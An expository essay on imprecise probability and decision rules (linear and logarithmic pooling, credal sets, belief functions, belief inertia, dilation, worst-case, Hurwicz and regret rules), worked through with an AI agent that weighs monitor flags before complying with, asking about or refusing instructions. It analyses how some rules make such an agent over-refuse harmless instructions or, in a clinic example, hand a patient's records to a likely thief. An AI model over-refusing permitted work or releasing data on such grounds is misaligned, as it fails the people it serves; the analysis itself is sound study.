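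Some designers of agent systems avoid the rule for this reason. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) describes a system that checks whether reports written by groups of AI agents are based on evidence. The system does not use full Dempster–Shafer combination because tool outputs within one investigation are not independent and modeling their dependence would take too much computation. Instead, it scores each report by the weighted share of claims that the evidence supports, giving more weight to direct observations than to inferences. Contradicted claims lower the score. When Kamelhar removed this penalty in a test with 1,000 samples, the average score rose by 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the score does not correct for two observations that share a source.

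### Averaging probabilities

An agent that uses ordinary probabilities can pool its monitors' estimates instead of multiplying their evidence. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average of the probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* takes a weighted geometric average of the probabilities for each possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When there are only two possibilities, this is equivalent to taking a weighted geometric average of the odds. The weights add up to 1 in both methods.

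Suppose one monitor gives a 2% probability of harm, another gives 80%, and they have equal weight. The linear pool averages the probabilities, which gives 41%. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 49 and 4 to 1, which gives odds of 2 to 7, or a probability of 22%. The agent asks in either case.

The methods differ most when a monitor reports zero. If the first monitor lowers its estimate from 2% to 0%, the linear pool falls only to 40%, but the logarithmic pool falls to 0% and would stay there however many other monitors disagreed. Logarithmic pooling therefore reproduces Zadeh's paradox when it combines the estimates of monitors A and B, giving the test exercise a probability of 1. Linear pooling gives sabotage and erasure 0.495 each and the test exercise 0.01.

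Mistakenly assigning zero probability to harm causes under-refusal, and assigning it to harmlessness causes over-refusal. A designer can prevent both errors by setting a minimum probability, but the result then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. With a minimum of 0.1%, the logarithmic pool of the two monitors' probabilities of harm is 6%, so the agent asks. With a minimum of 0.01%, it is 2%, so the agent complies.

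Linear pooling protects against this veto, but a single false alarm can keep the average too high. If one monitor in ten is wrongly certain of harm, the average is at least 10% whatever the other nine report. An agent that cannot ask, and whose refusal threshold is as low as 10%, will then refuse too often, because it will reject almost every instruction that the faulty monitor flags.

The result of linear pooling also depends on whether the agent pools before or after it updates. Suppose new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of harm for every monitor. If the agent averages 2% and 80% first and then updates, it gets 86% and refuses. If each monitor's estimate is updated first, the estimates become 16% and 97%, which average to 56%, and the agent asks. Logarithmic pooling gives 72% in either order.

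Neither method lets agreement strengthen a conclusion. If two monitors each report 60%, the pooled estimate is 60%, which is correct if one is a copy of the other but too low if they have independent evidence. Copies can still distort the result by giving one monitor's evidence extra weight. If the monitor at 80% has a copy and all three monitors are weighted equally, the linear pool rises from 41% to 54% without any new evidence.

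## Sets of probabilities

An agent can also keep every probability its evidence leaves open. If its records are compatible with any probability of harm from 2% to 20%, it uses the whole range instead of picking one number. Keynes had already doubted that every probability has a numerical value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* recounts. The philosopher Isaac Levi, from the 1970s, and the statistician Peter Walley, in a 1991 book, developed the idea into a full theory.

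### Lower and upper probabilities

Levi called such a set of probability distributions a *credal set*. The *lower probability* of an event is its smallest probability under any distribution in the set, and the *upper probability* is its largest. The upper probability of harm equals 1 minus the lower probability of harmlessness (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025, *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*). For example, if the probability of harm ranges from 2% to 20%, the probability of harmlessness ranges from 80% to 98%.

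The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion about everything and together represent one agent's beliefs. Lower and upper probabilities correspond to betting prices. Someone who would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if harm occurs, and would sell one for no less than 70 cents, has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.7 for harm.

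A range may have no single true value within it. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* gives the example of a two-candidate pre-election poll. If 40% of voters have pledged to vote for Smith, 45% for the opponent, and 15% are undecided, support for Smith ranges from 40% to 55%. The pollster may know every voter's mind and still have no single figure to report. Levi thought that beliefs could be unsettled in the same way, and distinguished this from having an exact degree of belief that one can't measure.

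To update a credal set, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every member, dropping any member that gave the evidence a probability of zero. With only two possibilities and a known likelihood ratio, it is enough to update the two ends of the range, because Bayes' rule keeps the members in order. Suppose the range is 2% to 20% and the monitor is the earlier one, whose flags multiply the odds of harm by nine and whose clearances divide them by nine:

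| Evidence | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm | Best action according to the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 2% | 20% | Some comply, some ask |
| One clearance | 0.2% | 2.7% | All comply |
| One flag | 16% | 69% | All ask |

The flag makes the range three times as wide, but every probability in the set now leads to the same decision. Width alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent knows enough to act. When the probabilities still lead to different decisions, the agent needs a further rule for choosing.

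### The same range as a belief function

For the question "harmful or harmless", a range of probabilities and a belief function are equivalent. Any range from *l* to *u* corresponds to a mass of *l* on harmful, 1 − *u* on harmless, and *u* − *l* on the whole frame. These masses are non-negative and add up to 1, so they form a valid mass function. Belief in harm is *l*, and the plausibility of harm is *l* + (*u* − *l*) = *u*.

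The conversion also works in reverse. Any mass function on these two possibilities that puts nothing on the empty set gives a range for the probability of harm, from the mass on harmful to 1 minus the mass on harmless. Converting that range back returns the original masses, so a range of 2% to 20% is equivalent to a mass of 0.02 on harmful, 0.80 on harmless and 0.18 uncommitted.

Credal sets and belief functions update differently on new evidence. Suppose an agent's range for the probability that an instruction is harmful is 0.2 to 0.6, and a monitor flags the instruction. The monitor works 80% of the time and flags everything when it fails. For an agent with a credal set, the flag has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the range becomes 0.56 to 0.88. An agent with a belief function represents the flag as a mass of 0.8 on "harmful", and Dempster's rule gives a range of 0.76 to 0.88.

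The upper ends are equal, but the lower ends differ because the agents treat the uncommitted 0.4 differently. Dempster's rule shifts most of it to harm after the flag, since none of it is committed to harmlessness. Conditioning keeps a member of the credal set that counts all 0.4 toward harmlessness, so the flag raises that member's probability of harm less. With a refusal threshold of 0.7, every probability in the belief function's range supports refusing, while some in the credal set still support asking.

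The theories also treat conflict differently. A range of probabilities has two numbers, its lower and upper bounds, but Smets's version of belief functions adds a third, the conflict mass on the empty set. A range therefore cannot express the conflict mass of 0.64 from the two monitors that contradicted each other. An agent with a credal set has to record that number separately, and so does an agent that uses Dempster's rule, because rescaling removes the conflict mass.

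With three or more possibilities, credal sets can express things that belief functions can't. Suppose an agent knows only that none of three explanations (sabotage, erasure and a test exercise) is more than 50% likely. Any one of them could have a probability of 0, so a matching mass function would put nothing on any single explanation. But each pair must have a probability of at least 0.5, because the explanation left out has at most 0.5. The mass function would therefore need 0.5 on each of the three pairs, which adds up to 1.5, when masses must sum to 1.

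Every belief function has a matching credal set, which contains all the distributions that give each event at least as much probability as the belief function does. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) illustrates this match. Some credal sets have no matching belief function, so credal sets are the more general representation. The match covers only the beliefs at one moment, however, and does not extend to how Dempster's rule would update them.

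### Experts at 5% and 95%

Suppose one expert puts the probability of harm at 5% and another puts it at 95%. If the agent includes both opinions and every probability between them, its range is 5% to 95%. With no evidence, its range would be 0% to 100%. The two ranges are almost identical, even though the agent has two strong opinions in the first case.

Walley tentatively proposed the width of the range as a measure of how much evidence the agent has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this measure fails when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. The range is then wide, so the agent may mistake conflict for ignorance and look for more opinions when it should find out which witness is wrong. Under Dempster's rule, such conflict looked like a known 50% risk, so an agent can't diagnose conflict from the final range in either representation.

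The small difference between a lower bound of 0.05 and one of 0 matters once more evidence comes in. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 9 moves the experts' range to between 0.32 and 0.99 but leaves the range from 0 to 1 unchanged.

The agent could avoid some of this loss by keeping the two opinions and leaving out everything between them, but whether it may do so is an old dispute. A set of distributions is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members, so the range from 0.05 to 0.95 is convex but the set {0.05, 0.95} is not. Levi required convexity because he regarded each average as a possible compromise, which someone still undecided between two opinions should not rule out.

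*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 1992) objects that convex sets of probabilities cannot express some natural constraints, such as independence. Suppose an expert thinks that each of two monitors has a 1/3 chance of having failed, independently of the other. A second expert agrees that the failures are independent but puts each chance at 2/3. The average of their distributions gives each monitor a 1/2 chance of having failed, so if the failures were independent, the probability that both had failed would be 1/4. But the average probability that both have failed is (1/9 + 4/9) ÷ 2, or 5/18. A convex set that contains both experts' distributions must also contain this average, which treats the failures as related although both experts think they are independent.

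Levi's side can reasonably answer that if the agent doesn't know which expert to trust, one failed monitor is evidence that the pessimist is right, and so should raise the probability that the other monitor has failed too. The average describes an agent in that position, but not a group that agrees the monitors fail independently and disagrees only about the failure rate, which is the case Kyburg and Pittarelli care about. They later dropped convexity altogether in *Set-based bayesianism* (1996), but kept Levi's decision rule.

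For a single instruction, including every probability between the experts' estimates doesn't change any action's lowest or highest expected loss, since both always occur at an end of the range. It can change which actions are best under at least one probability in the set. If one expert puts the probability of harm at 2% and another at 95%, the first would comply and the second would refuse. Neither would ask, but asking would be best at the average of their estimates.

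A recent argument for convexity comes from regulation. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, consider a regulator who sees only a model's test results and wants to keep out every provider that breaks a rule, and no others. They prove that a licensing scheme can do this exactly when the set of forbidden result distributions is convex and closed (that is, includes its boundary). Suppose a rule forbids error rates above 10% for either of two groups of users. One model has rates of 14% and 4%, and another has 4% and 14%. A provider that picks between them at random for each user gets 9% for both groups and passes, without improving either model. This is a strong reason to make a ban convex, but Levi's question was about belief, where nobody is mixing the members of the set to get around a rule.

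### Where the set comes from

One way to build a credal set is to combine the predictions of several models. If five classifiers with different training put the probability of harm at 3%, 4%, 6%, 9% and 12%, the agent can use the range from 3% to 12%. Chau and colleagues list this method along with building sets from mass functions and from prediction intervals. But the range measures how much the models disagree, not how far they are from the truth. Classifiers trained on the same flawed examples will give similar probabilities, so the range will be narrow and wrong. Adding a classifier can widen the range but never narrow it, so a single bad model can also make the range too wide to be useful.

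Sets also arise when an agent knows how reliable its sources are but not how their errors are related. In the example of two monitors that each had a 40% chance of having failed, belief in harm depended on how often they failed together. An agent that has no idea how often they do can keep the whole range, from 0.6 to 1, but such ranges are often very wide. For example, if two monitors are each right 90% of the time, 5% of instructions are harmful, and both monitors flag an instruction, the probability of harm can be anywhere from 30% to 100% when the agent assumes nothing about how their errors overlap.

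A third method uses a *likelihood cut-off*. The agent calculates how probable the observed data would be under each possible harm rate, then discards every rate that makes the data much less probable than the best-fitting rate does. Suppose 1 of 20 past instructions was harmful. The best-fitting rate is 5%. If the agent keeps every rate that makes the data at least 15% as probable as the best-fitting rate does, the range runs from 0.3% to 20%. Raising the cut-off to 50% narrows the range to between 1.2% and 13%. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, because the data don't determine it.

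Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* builds the range from counts. It extends the Beta distributions of the single-probability approach, in which Beta(*a*, *b*) acts like a record of *a* harmful and *b* harmless cases. Before seeing any data, the agent takes every Beta distribution whose two numbers add up to a fixed total *s*, commonly 2. This is like starting with two imaginary cases and refusing to say whether they were harmful. After *k* harmful cases in *n*, a member that started with Beta(*a*, 2 − *a*) has an average of (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*n* + 2). Letting *a* run from 0 to 2 gives the range:

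*k* ÷ (*n* + 2) to (*k* + 2) ÷ (*n* + 2)

| Past cases | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 harmful in 1 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 1 harmful in 20 | 0.045 | 0.136 |
| 0 harmful in 59 | 0 | 0.033 |
| 100 harmful in 200 | 0.495 | 0.505 |

The width of the range is always 2 ÷ (*n* + 2), so it depends only on the number of cases, *n*. In this model, a narrow range therefore means a lot of evidence. The range is about 0.01 wide for the log with 100 harmful cases in 200, and 1 wide for an empty log.

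After a single harmful case, the two usual starting distributions for ignorance, Beta(1, 1) and Beta(0.5, 0.5), led to different actions. The range of 0.333 to 1 includes both of their estimates, which shows that one case is too little evidence to decide between those actions. The range also stays the same if a designer splits harm into sabotage, fraud and obstruction, because the two imaginary cases could still both be harmful.

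This caution makes the agent ask more questions. An agent that starts from Beta(1, 1) can comply without asking after 29 harmless cases in a row. If it waits until every distribution in the imprecise Dirichlet model with *s* = 2 supports complying, it needs 59. A larger *s* would make it wait longer, and the evidence gives no reason to set *s* to 2.

### When an open mind cannot learn

An agent that wanted to assume nothing would start with a probability range from 0 to 1, and the range would stay that wide however much evidence the agent saw. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

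Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't change a set that contains every probability of harm from 0 to 1. A member that starts at 0 stays at 0, one that starts at 1 stays at 1, and the rest still cover everything in between. Leaving out 0 and 1 doesn't help, because for any finite amount of evidence of harm, some members start close enough to 0 to remain low. Suppose ten independent monitors all flag an instruction, each with a likelihood ratio of 9. Together they multiply the odds of harm by about 3.5 billion. A member that started with odds of 1 to 3.5 billion is now at 50%, and another that started lower still is now at 1%.

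Learning a rate from past cases has the same problem. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* discusses James Joyce's example of someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and then sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips. If the credal set contains every distribution over the bias, the probability of heads on the next flip still ranges from 0 to 1, even though most people would conclude that the coin is close to fair.

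Joyce accepts this, writing that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Learning from flips requires some prior view about what they indicate, which a truly ignorant person lacks. Joyce also mentions that those who disagree could require every member of the set to start within some moderate interval and rule out no range of biases entirely.

Vallinder proves that for any value in the starting interval, and any data, some permitted member ends up at that value, so the data never narrow the interval. The proof uses Beta distributions with very large parameters, which work like counts of imaginary past observations. Suppose an agent lets the probability of harm start anywhere from 1% to 50%, and then sees 1,000 harmless instructions in a row. The member with Beta(3600, 4400) starts at 45%, as if it were based on 3,600 harmful and 4,400 harmless instructions, and ends at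 3600 ÷ 9000, or 40%. A member with the same starting value but larger parameters would have moved even less. Each member would approach the true rate eventually, but however much data the agent sees, the set contains other members that have barely moved.

This explains why Walley's model does learn, although its range for the next instruction also starts at 0 to 1. It leaves open whether the two imaginary cases are harmful but fixes their number, so no member of the set can be arbitrarily slow to change as real cases accumulate. Some inertia remains at the lower end of the range. If the log holds 60 harmless cases and no harmful ones, the range is 0 to 3.2%. One flag from the monitor raises the upper end to 23%, and ten flags raise it to nearly 100%, but the lower end stays at 0 until the log contains a harmful case. Until then, a rule that refuses only when the lower probability passes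 a threshold would never refuse, however many flags the monitor raised. A designer can fix this by giving the base rate a small positive minimum.

Vallinder argues more broadly that inertia threatens almost every belief, not only beliefs about coins. Joyce holds that a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, which before any evidence means nearly all distributions. Learning the objective chance of an event would narrow the range, but agents seldom learn chances directly. They infer them from frequencies, physical symmetry or experts, and an agent with a fully open mind has no grounds for trusting any of these. In the archive, the agent would have to start out open about whether the monitor was accurate, whether the log was relevant and whether the lawyer knew anything, so it would learn nothing from them.

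Defenders of credal sets have several replies. Walley thought a completely open prior was a trivial model that nobody should expect to be useful, and that a nearly open one can work well. If the agent starts at 0.1% to 99.9% and knows the monitors' accuracy, three flags raise the lower end to 42% and five raise it to 98%. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argues that a completely open prior is never a legitimate state of belief. These replies work, but accepting them means giving up the idea that the evidence alone determines the set. Someone has to choose 0.1% instead of 0.001%, which is the kind of choice credal sets were supposed to avoid.

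Another reply changes the updating rule so that the agent discards members of the set that gave the evidence a very low probability. Vallinder notes that with a fixed threshold, the result can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and one member assigns a probability of 0.25 to a flag from monitor A and 0.5 to a flag from monitor B. Given a flag from B, its probability for a flag from A rises to 0.4. The agent discards this member if A flags first, but keeps it after both flags if B flags first. A fixed threshold can also eliminate every member. A cut-off relative to the member that gave the evidence the highest probability avoids this, since that member always survives.

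The agent could also attach a weight to each member of the set and let the weights change with evidence. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the range might still be 0 to 1, but the agent would have far more confidence in values near 0.5. This lets the agent learn again, but the weighted set looks much like the Bayesian's distribution over rates.

Inertia therefore rules out starting from nothing, but it is a weaker objection to credal sets in general. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that some imprecise models still do better than single probabilities when judged on coherence, learning and insensitivity to how someone describes the problem. Walley's model supports this view because it learns from cases and its answer doesn't depend on how a designer divides up the kinds of harm.

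### When evidence widens the range

A credal set can also lose precision that it already had. Suppose the base rate of harm is exactly 5%, and the agent has a monitor that always identifies harm correctly and reports the result with a red or green light. The agent has no idea which color means harmful and which means harmless. The meaning of the colors does not depend on the instruction.

Let *b* be the probability that red means harmful. A red light appears if the instruction is harmful and red means harmful, which has a probability of 0.05*b*, or if the instruction is harmless and red means harmless, which has a probability of 0.95(1 − *b*). The probability of harm after a red light is therefore:

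0.05*b* ÷ [0.05*b* + 0.95(1 − *b*)]

| Probability that red means harmful | Probability of harm after red | Probability of harm after green |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 84% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 84% | 0.05% |

Since *b* could be anything between 0 and 1, so could the probability of harm after a red light or a green one. Whichever light comes on, a precise, well-founded probability of 5% widens to the whole range, an effect called *dilation*. Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld described an example to I. J. Good after Good published the theorem on free evidence in 1967. Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

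The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a reason to reject credal sets. In his example, a fair coin has a sentence written on one side and its negation on the other, with the true one on the heads side. The agent has no idea which is true and can't see which side is heads. Seeing the sentence land face up seems to be no evidence about heads, yet it turns the agent's probability of heads from 1/2 into a range from 0 to 1. White adds that an agent's present beliefs should match what it expects to believe later. By that principle, if the agent knows that its range will be 0 to 1 whichever side lands face up, its range should be 0 to 1 before the toss.

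Part of the answer is that the light is relevant. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that dilation can happen only if the signal is evidence for the event under some members of the set and evidence against it under others. For the range to extend below 5% after a red light, some member's probability of harm must fall given red, so red is evidence against harm under that member. For the range to extend above 5%, red must be evidence for harm under another member. If harm and the light were independent under every member, all the probabilities would stay at 5%, but in the example they are independent only under the member with *b* = 0.5. Joyce replied to White that not knowing how two events interact is different from knowing that they don't.

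The worry about future beliefs can also be answered, because each member's present belief equals the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The member that believes red means harmful with a probability of 99% expects a red light 5.9% of the time, when it will move to 84%, and a green light otherwise, when it will move to 0.05%. The average is 5%, its present belief. The set has the same range after red as after green, but the members that rise after red are the ones that would have fallen after green. White's argument depends on treating the range as the agent's whole belief, when it is only a summary of the set.

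Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. In their view, White wrongly treats a signal that leaves an estimate unchanged as necessarily independent, and Joyce wrongly supposes that the theory requires the estimate to spread. A designer who knows that a signal should not change an estimate can build this into the set, so dilation shows only that the designer left something out. For instance, if a technician wires the lights by tossing a fair coin, *b* is 0.5 and the agent should stay at 5%. Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed a complete account of when dilation occurs, but *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, by Nielsen and Stewart, gives exceptions to it. These exceptions do not affect the simpler argument from independence.

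Setting *b* to 0.5 when nobody knows how the lights were wired applies the principle of indifference again. A Bayesian who does this keeps the probability of harm at 5%. So does an agent that uses Dempster's rule, even if it leaves all its mass about the wiring uncommitted. After a red light, the rule combines the 0.05 on "harmful" with "red means harmful", and the 0.95 on "harmless" with "red means harmless", so the belief and plausibility of harm are both 5%. The agent also becomes 95% sure that red means harmless, although it started with no information about the wiring. As in the puzzle about the three files, Dempster's rule gives an exact answer that the evidence doesn't support, while a credal set gives a range that may be too wide to use.

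Dilation can also make an agent better off not looking at evidence. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out that dilation conflicts with the theorem that free evidence is always worth having. Suppose the archive agent can't ask questions and judges each action by its worst expected loss over the set. At 5% it complies, with an expected loss of 0.45. After either light, complying could have an expected loss of up to 9 and refusing up to 1, so it refuses. Before the light comes on, the agent can calculate that always refusing has an expected loss of 0.95, so it should accept a loss of up to 0.5 to keep the monitor switched off. If it looks anyway, it refuses every instruction, including the 95% that are harmless.

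Henry Kyburg avoided this by having people rely on the most precise estimate their evidence supports, which here means ignoring the light and staying at 5%. That prevents the over-refusal but departs from the rule of conditioning every member of the set. Finding the label is a better option, if someone can do it. The monitor is never wrong, so knowing what the colors mean would reduce the expected loss from 0.45 to zero.

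## Choosing an action when the probability is a range

A range of probabilities does not by itself determine what an agent should do. Suppose the archive agent's best estimate is that an instruction has a 5% probability of harm, but its evidence is so limited that the probability could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. If it can only comply or refuse, it should refuse when the probability is above 10%, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold. At 1%, complying has the lower expected loss (0.09, compared with 0.99 for refusing), while at 15%, refusing does (0.85, compared with 1.35 for complying).

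An agent that uses its best estimate complies, because 0.45 is less than 0.95. An agent that doesn't pick a single number needs another way to compare the two actions, and the rules theorists have proposed give different answers in this case.

### The worst-case rule

Under the *worst-case rule*, the agent finds each action's largest expected loss over the credal set, then takes the action for which that loss is smallest. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares this to a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities that hurt the agent most. Researchers usually work with gains instead of losses and call the rule Gamma-maximin.

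The highest expected loss from complying is 1.35, at a 15% probability of harm, and the highest from refusing is 0.99, at 1%. The agent refuses because 0.99 is the lower of the two. This is how caution about ignorance produces over-refusal. If 5% of such instructions are harmful, refusing 100 of them blocks 95 harmless ones, for a total loss of 95, while complying with all 100 carries out 5 harmful ones, for a loss of 45. If the true rate is 15%, the agent is right to refuse, because refusing loses 85 and complying loses 135. If the true rate is 1%, refusing loses 99 and complying loses 9.

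The agent refuses because the range is wide. If more evidence narrowed the range to between 3% and 7% and left the best estimate at 5%, the highest expected loss would be 0.63 for complying and 0.97 for refusing, so the agent would comply. A designer could not get this behavior by lowering the threshold for a single probability. With a threshold of 4%, for example, the agent would refuse in both cases, because the best estimate is 5% in each. The extra refusals are worthwhile only if poorly understood instructions do more harm than the best estimates suggest. If the estimates are right on average, these refusals increase losses.

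A Bayesian can object that the rule compares complying at 15% with refusing at 1%, although no instruction has both probabilities. Some algebra shows what the comparison amounts to. With a lower probability *l* and an upper probability *u*, the agent refuses when 9*u* is greater than 1 − *l*, which is the same as:

0.9*u* + 0.1*l* > 0.1

So the agent acts as if it had a single probability nine tenths of the way up the range, here 13.6%, and compared it with the usual 10% threshold. The nine tenths comes from the losses, 9 ÷ (9 + 1), so in effect the agent treats harm as more likely because it would be worse.

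If refusing has the larger possible loss instead, the worst-case rule pushes the agent toward complying. Suppose a caller tells a clinic's agent that they are an emergency doctor and asks for an unconscious patient's medication list. Most such callers are identity thieves. The best estimate that this one is genuine is 5%, within a range of 1% to 15%. Giving the list to a thief has a loss of 1, and refusing a real doctor, which leaves the patient without safe treatment, has a loss of 9. By the best estimate, complying has an expected loss of 0.95 and refusing 0.45, so the agent should refuse. But the highest expected loss within the range is 0.99 for complying and 1.35 for refusing, so an agent following the worst-case rule would hand over the list. A designer who adopts that rule because it seems safe is assuming that refusing never does much damage.

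In the archive case, the two agents agree when asking has a low enough loss. If that loss is 0.3, the agent with a best estimate of 5% asks, because complying has an expected loss of 0.45. The worst-case agent also asks, because refusing has a worst-case expected loss of 0.99. When asking has a loss of 0.3, the worst-case agent complies only if the upper probability is below 3.3% and refuses only if the lower probability is above 70%, so its caution leads it to ask more questions rather than refuse more often. If asking has a loss of 0.6, the first agent complies but the worst-case agent still asks. If nobody is available to answer, the worst-case agent refuses.

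### Instructions without precedents

The worst-case rule matters most for instructions that an agent has rarely seen. Suppose the agent can't ask and has a log of *n* similar cases, all harmless. A Bayesian agent that initially treats every harm rate as equally likely puts the probability of harm at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). It complies once this falls below 10%, which takes 9 cases. A worst-case agent that uses Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model has a range from 0 to 2 ÷ (*n* + 2). It complies once 9 times the upper end is less than 1, which takes 17 cases.

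The gap is the same when some precedents were harmful. With *k* harmful cases in the log, the Bayesian needs 10*k* + 9 cases in total and the worst-case agent needs 10*k* + 17, so the worst-case agent always needs eight more for each kind of instruction. Eight more cases matter little for a common instruction. But if an agent meets a thousand kinds of harmless instruction, and someone reviews every refusal and logs the answer, the Bayesian refuses 9,000 harmless instructions before it has learned to follow them all, and the worst-case agent refuses 17,000. Without the reviews, neither agent ever learns, because a refusal does not reveal whether the instruction was harmful.

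The extra caution does protect against being misled by an early run of harmless cases. If 20% of instructions of some kind are harmful, there is a 13% chance that the first 9 are all harmless and a 2% chance that the first 17 are.

A Bayesian can reproduce the worst-case agent's choices exactly. The point nine tenths of the way up Walley's range is (*k* + 1.8) ÷ (*n* + 2), which is the estimate of a Bayesian who starts with Beta(1.8, 0.2). Before seeing any cases, that Bayesian expects 90% of unfamiliar instructions to be harmful. In the clinic, where the losses are reversed, the matching Bayesian starts at 10%. For a choice between complying and refusing, the worst-case rule therefore works like a pessimistic prior that depends on the stakes. Using the rule here should be as hard to defend as a 90% prior, unless there is a separate reason to guard against bad outcomes.

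### Between the worst case and the best

Under the worst-case rule, an agent ignores how well an action might turn out. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed weighing the best case as well as the worst. Under *Hurwicz's rule*, the agent multiplies each action's worst figure by a pessimism index between 0 and 1, multiplies its best figure by 1 minus the index, and adds the results. An index of 1 gives the worst-case rule, and with an index of 0 the agent judges every action by its best case.

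For the range of 1% to 15%, the archive agent complies if its index is below 0.68 and refuses if it is higher. If it can ask, it complies below 0.17 and asks above that. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reports Thomas Strat's suggestion to read the index as the probability that the unknown part will turn out badly. On this reading, a designer who did not trust a single probability of harm still has to supply a single probability for the index.

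An optimistic agent can also refuse under this rule. With no evidence at all, the range is 0 to 1, and an agent with an index of 0.2 assigns 1.8 to complying, 0.2 to refusing and 0.3 to asking. Refusing has the lowest figure, so the agent refuses without asking. The rule judges each action separately, so the agent treats the instruction as probably harmless when it considers complying and as probably harmful when it considers refusing.

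Under *minimax regret*, the agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best action in the same situation. Denœux describes a version by Ronald Yager that calculates regret separately for harmful and harmless instructions, then weights the results by the masses of a belief function. In the archive, the best action in each situation has a loss of zero, so regret equals loss and the agent refuses, as it would under the worst-case rule.

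A designer could instead calculate regret at each probability in the range. At 15%, complying has an expected loss of 1.35 and refusing has one of 0.85, so the regret from complying is 0.50. At 1%, the regret from refusing is 0.90. These are the largest regrets for each action, and the agent complies because 0.50 is smaller. Two reasonable readings of "regret" therefore lead to opposite actions on the same instruction.

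An action's largest regret also depends on which other actions are available. In an example from Denœux, an investor choosing among four stocks picks one with a largest regret of 26 over another with 27. Adding a fifth stock raises the first stock's largest regret to 30 and leaves the second's at 27, so the investor switches to the second, even though the new stock has a largest regret of 49 and would not be chosen itself. Something similar happens in the archive example when regret is calculated at each probability. Adding the option to ask raises the largest regret from complying from 0.50 to 1.05, because asking would have been better at 15%, while the largest regret from refusing stays at 0.90. Refusing now ranks above complying, so an agent that finds nobody to ask may refuse unless it recalculates the regrets without that option.

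Smets's *betting probability* gives a different result because it divides the uncommitted mass equally between harm and no harm. A range of 1% to 15% leaves 14% uncommitted, and half of that goes to harm, so the betting probability is 8% and the agent complies. Smets argued that betting with a single probability protects an agent from Dutch books.

As before, splitting harm into three kinds changes the answer. The betting probability rises to 11.5%, so the agent refuses. Nic Wilson proved that dividing the frame more finely in different ways can put the expected loss anywhere between the lower and upper figures. Denœux calls the choice of frame a critical design issue that people often overlook.

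Hurwicz's rule avoids both problems. Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz assumed that neither removing an unchosen option nor listing the same possibility twice should change the choice. With two further conditions and some technical assumptions, they proved that a totally ignorant agent should consider only the best and worst results of each action. Denœux regards this as a strong argument for Hurwicz's rule. The proof is weaker as guidance for the archive because it doesn't specify how pessimistic the agent should be, and when the probability range is wide, the pessimism index determines the action.

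### Rules that permit more than one action

Other theorists accept that the evidence may not single out one action, and look for rules that remove only the bad ones. *E-admissibility*, which Levi defended, permits any action that has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. *Maximality*, which Walley favored, removes an action only if some other action is better under every probability in the set. *Interval dominance* removes an action only if its lowest expected loss is greater than the highest expected loss of some other action.

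The table applies all the rules to a probability range of 1% to 15%. If the agent can't ask, each rule compares the figures for complying and refusing.

| Rule | Comply | Refuse | Choice without asking | Choice if asking has a loss of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss at the best estimate, 5% | 0.45 | 0.95 | Comply | Ask |
| Worst case | 1.35 | 0.99 | Refuse | Ask |
| Regret for harmful and harmless cases | 1.35 | 0.99 | Refuse | Ask |
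| Regret at each probability | 0.50 | 0.90 | Comply | Ask |
| Hurwicz, pessimism index 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.92 | Comply | Ask |
| Betting probability, 8% | 0.72 | 0.92 | Comply | Ask |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | 0.09 to 1.35 | 0.85 to 0.99 | Either | Comply or ask |

Troffaes notes that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two actions. They can disagree when there are three. Suppose asking has a loss of 0.95. Asking is then never the best action, because complying is better when the probability is below 10.6% and refusing is better when it is above 5%, which together cover every probability. E-admissibility therefore excludes asking, but maximality permits it because neither complying nor refusing alone is better than asking at every probability in the range.

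The worst-case rule selects asking, since 0.95 is less than 0.99, even though asking is not the best action at any probability in the agent's range. Troffaes gives a similar example with a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28% and 70%. Of six bets, the worst-case rule picks one that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, though that bet is not the best at any probability.

Troffaes argues against such choices by allowing the agent to randomize. In the archive case, an agent that complies with a probability of 10% and otherwise refuses has an expected loss of 0.9 whatever the probability of harm. That is lower than the 0.95 for asking, and by the worst-case standard it is also better than refusing. A strict worst-case agent that could not ask would therefore carry out one in ten of these deletions at random. Few companies would accept that, even though it follows from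 a rule they might adopt for safety.

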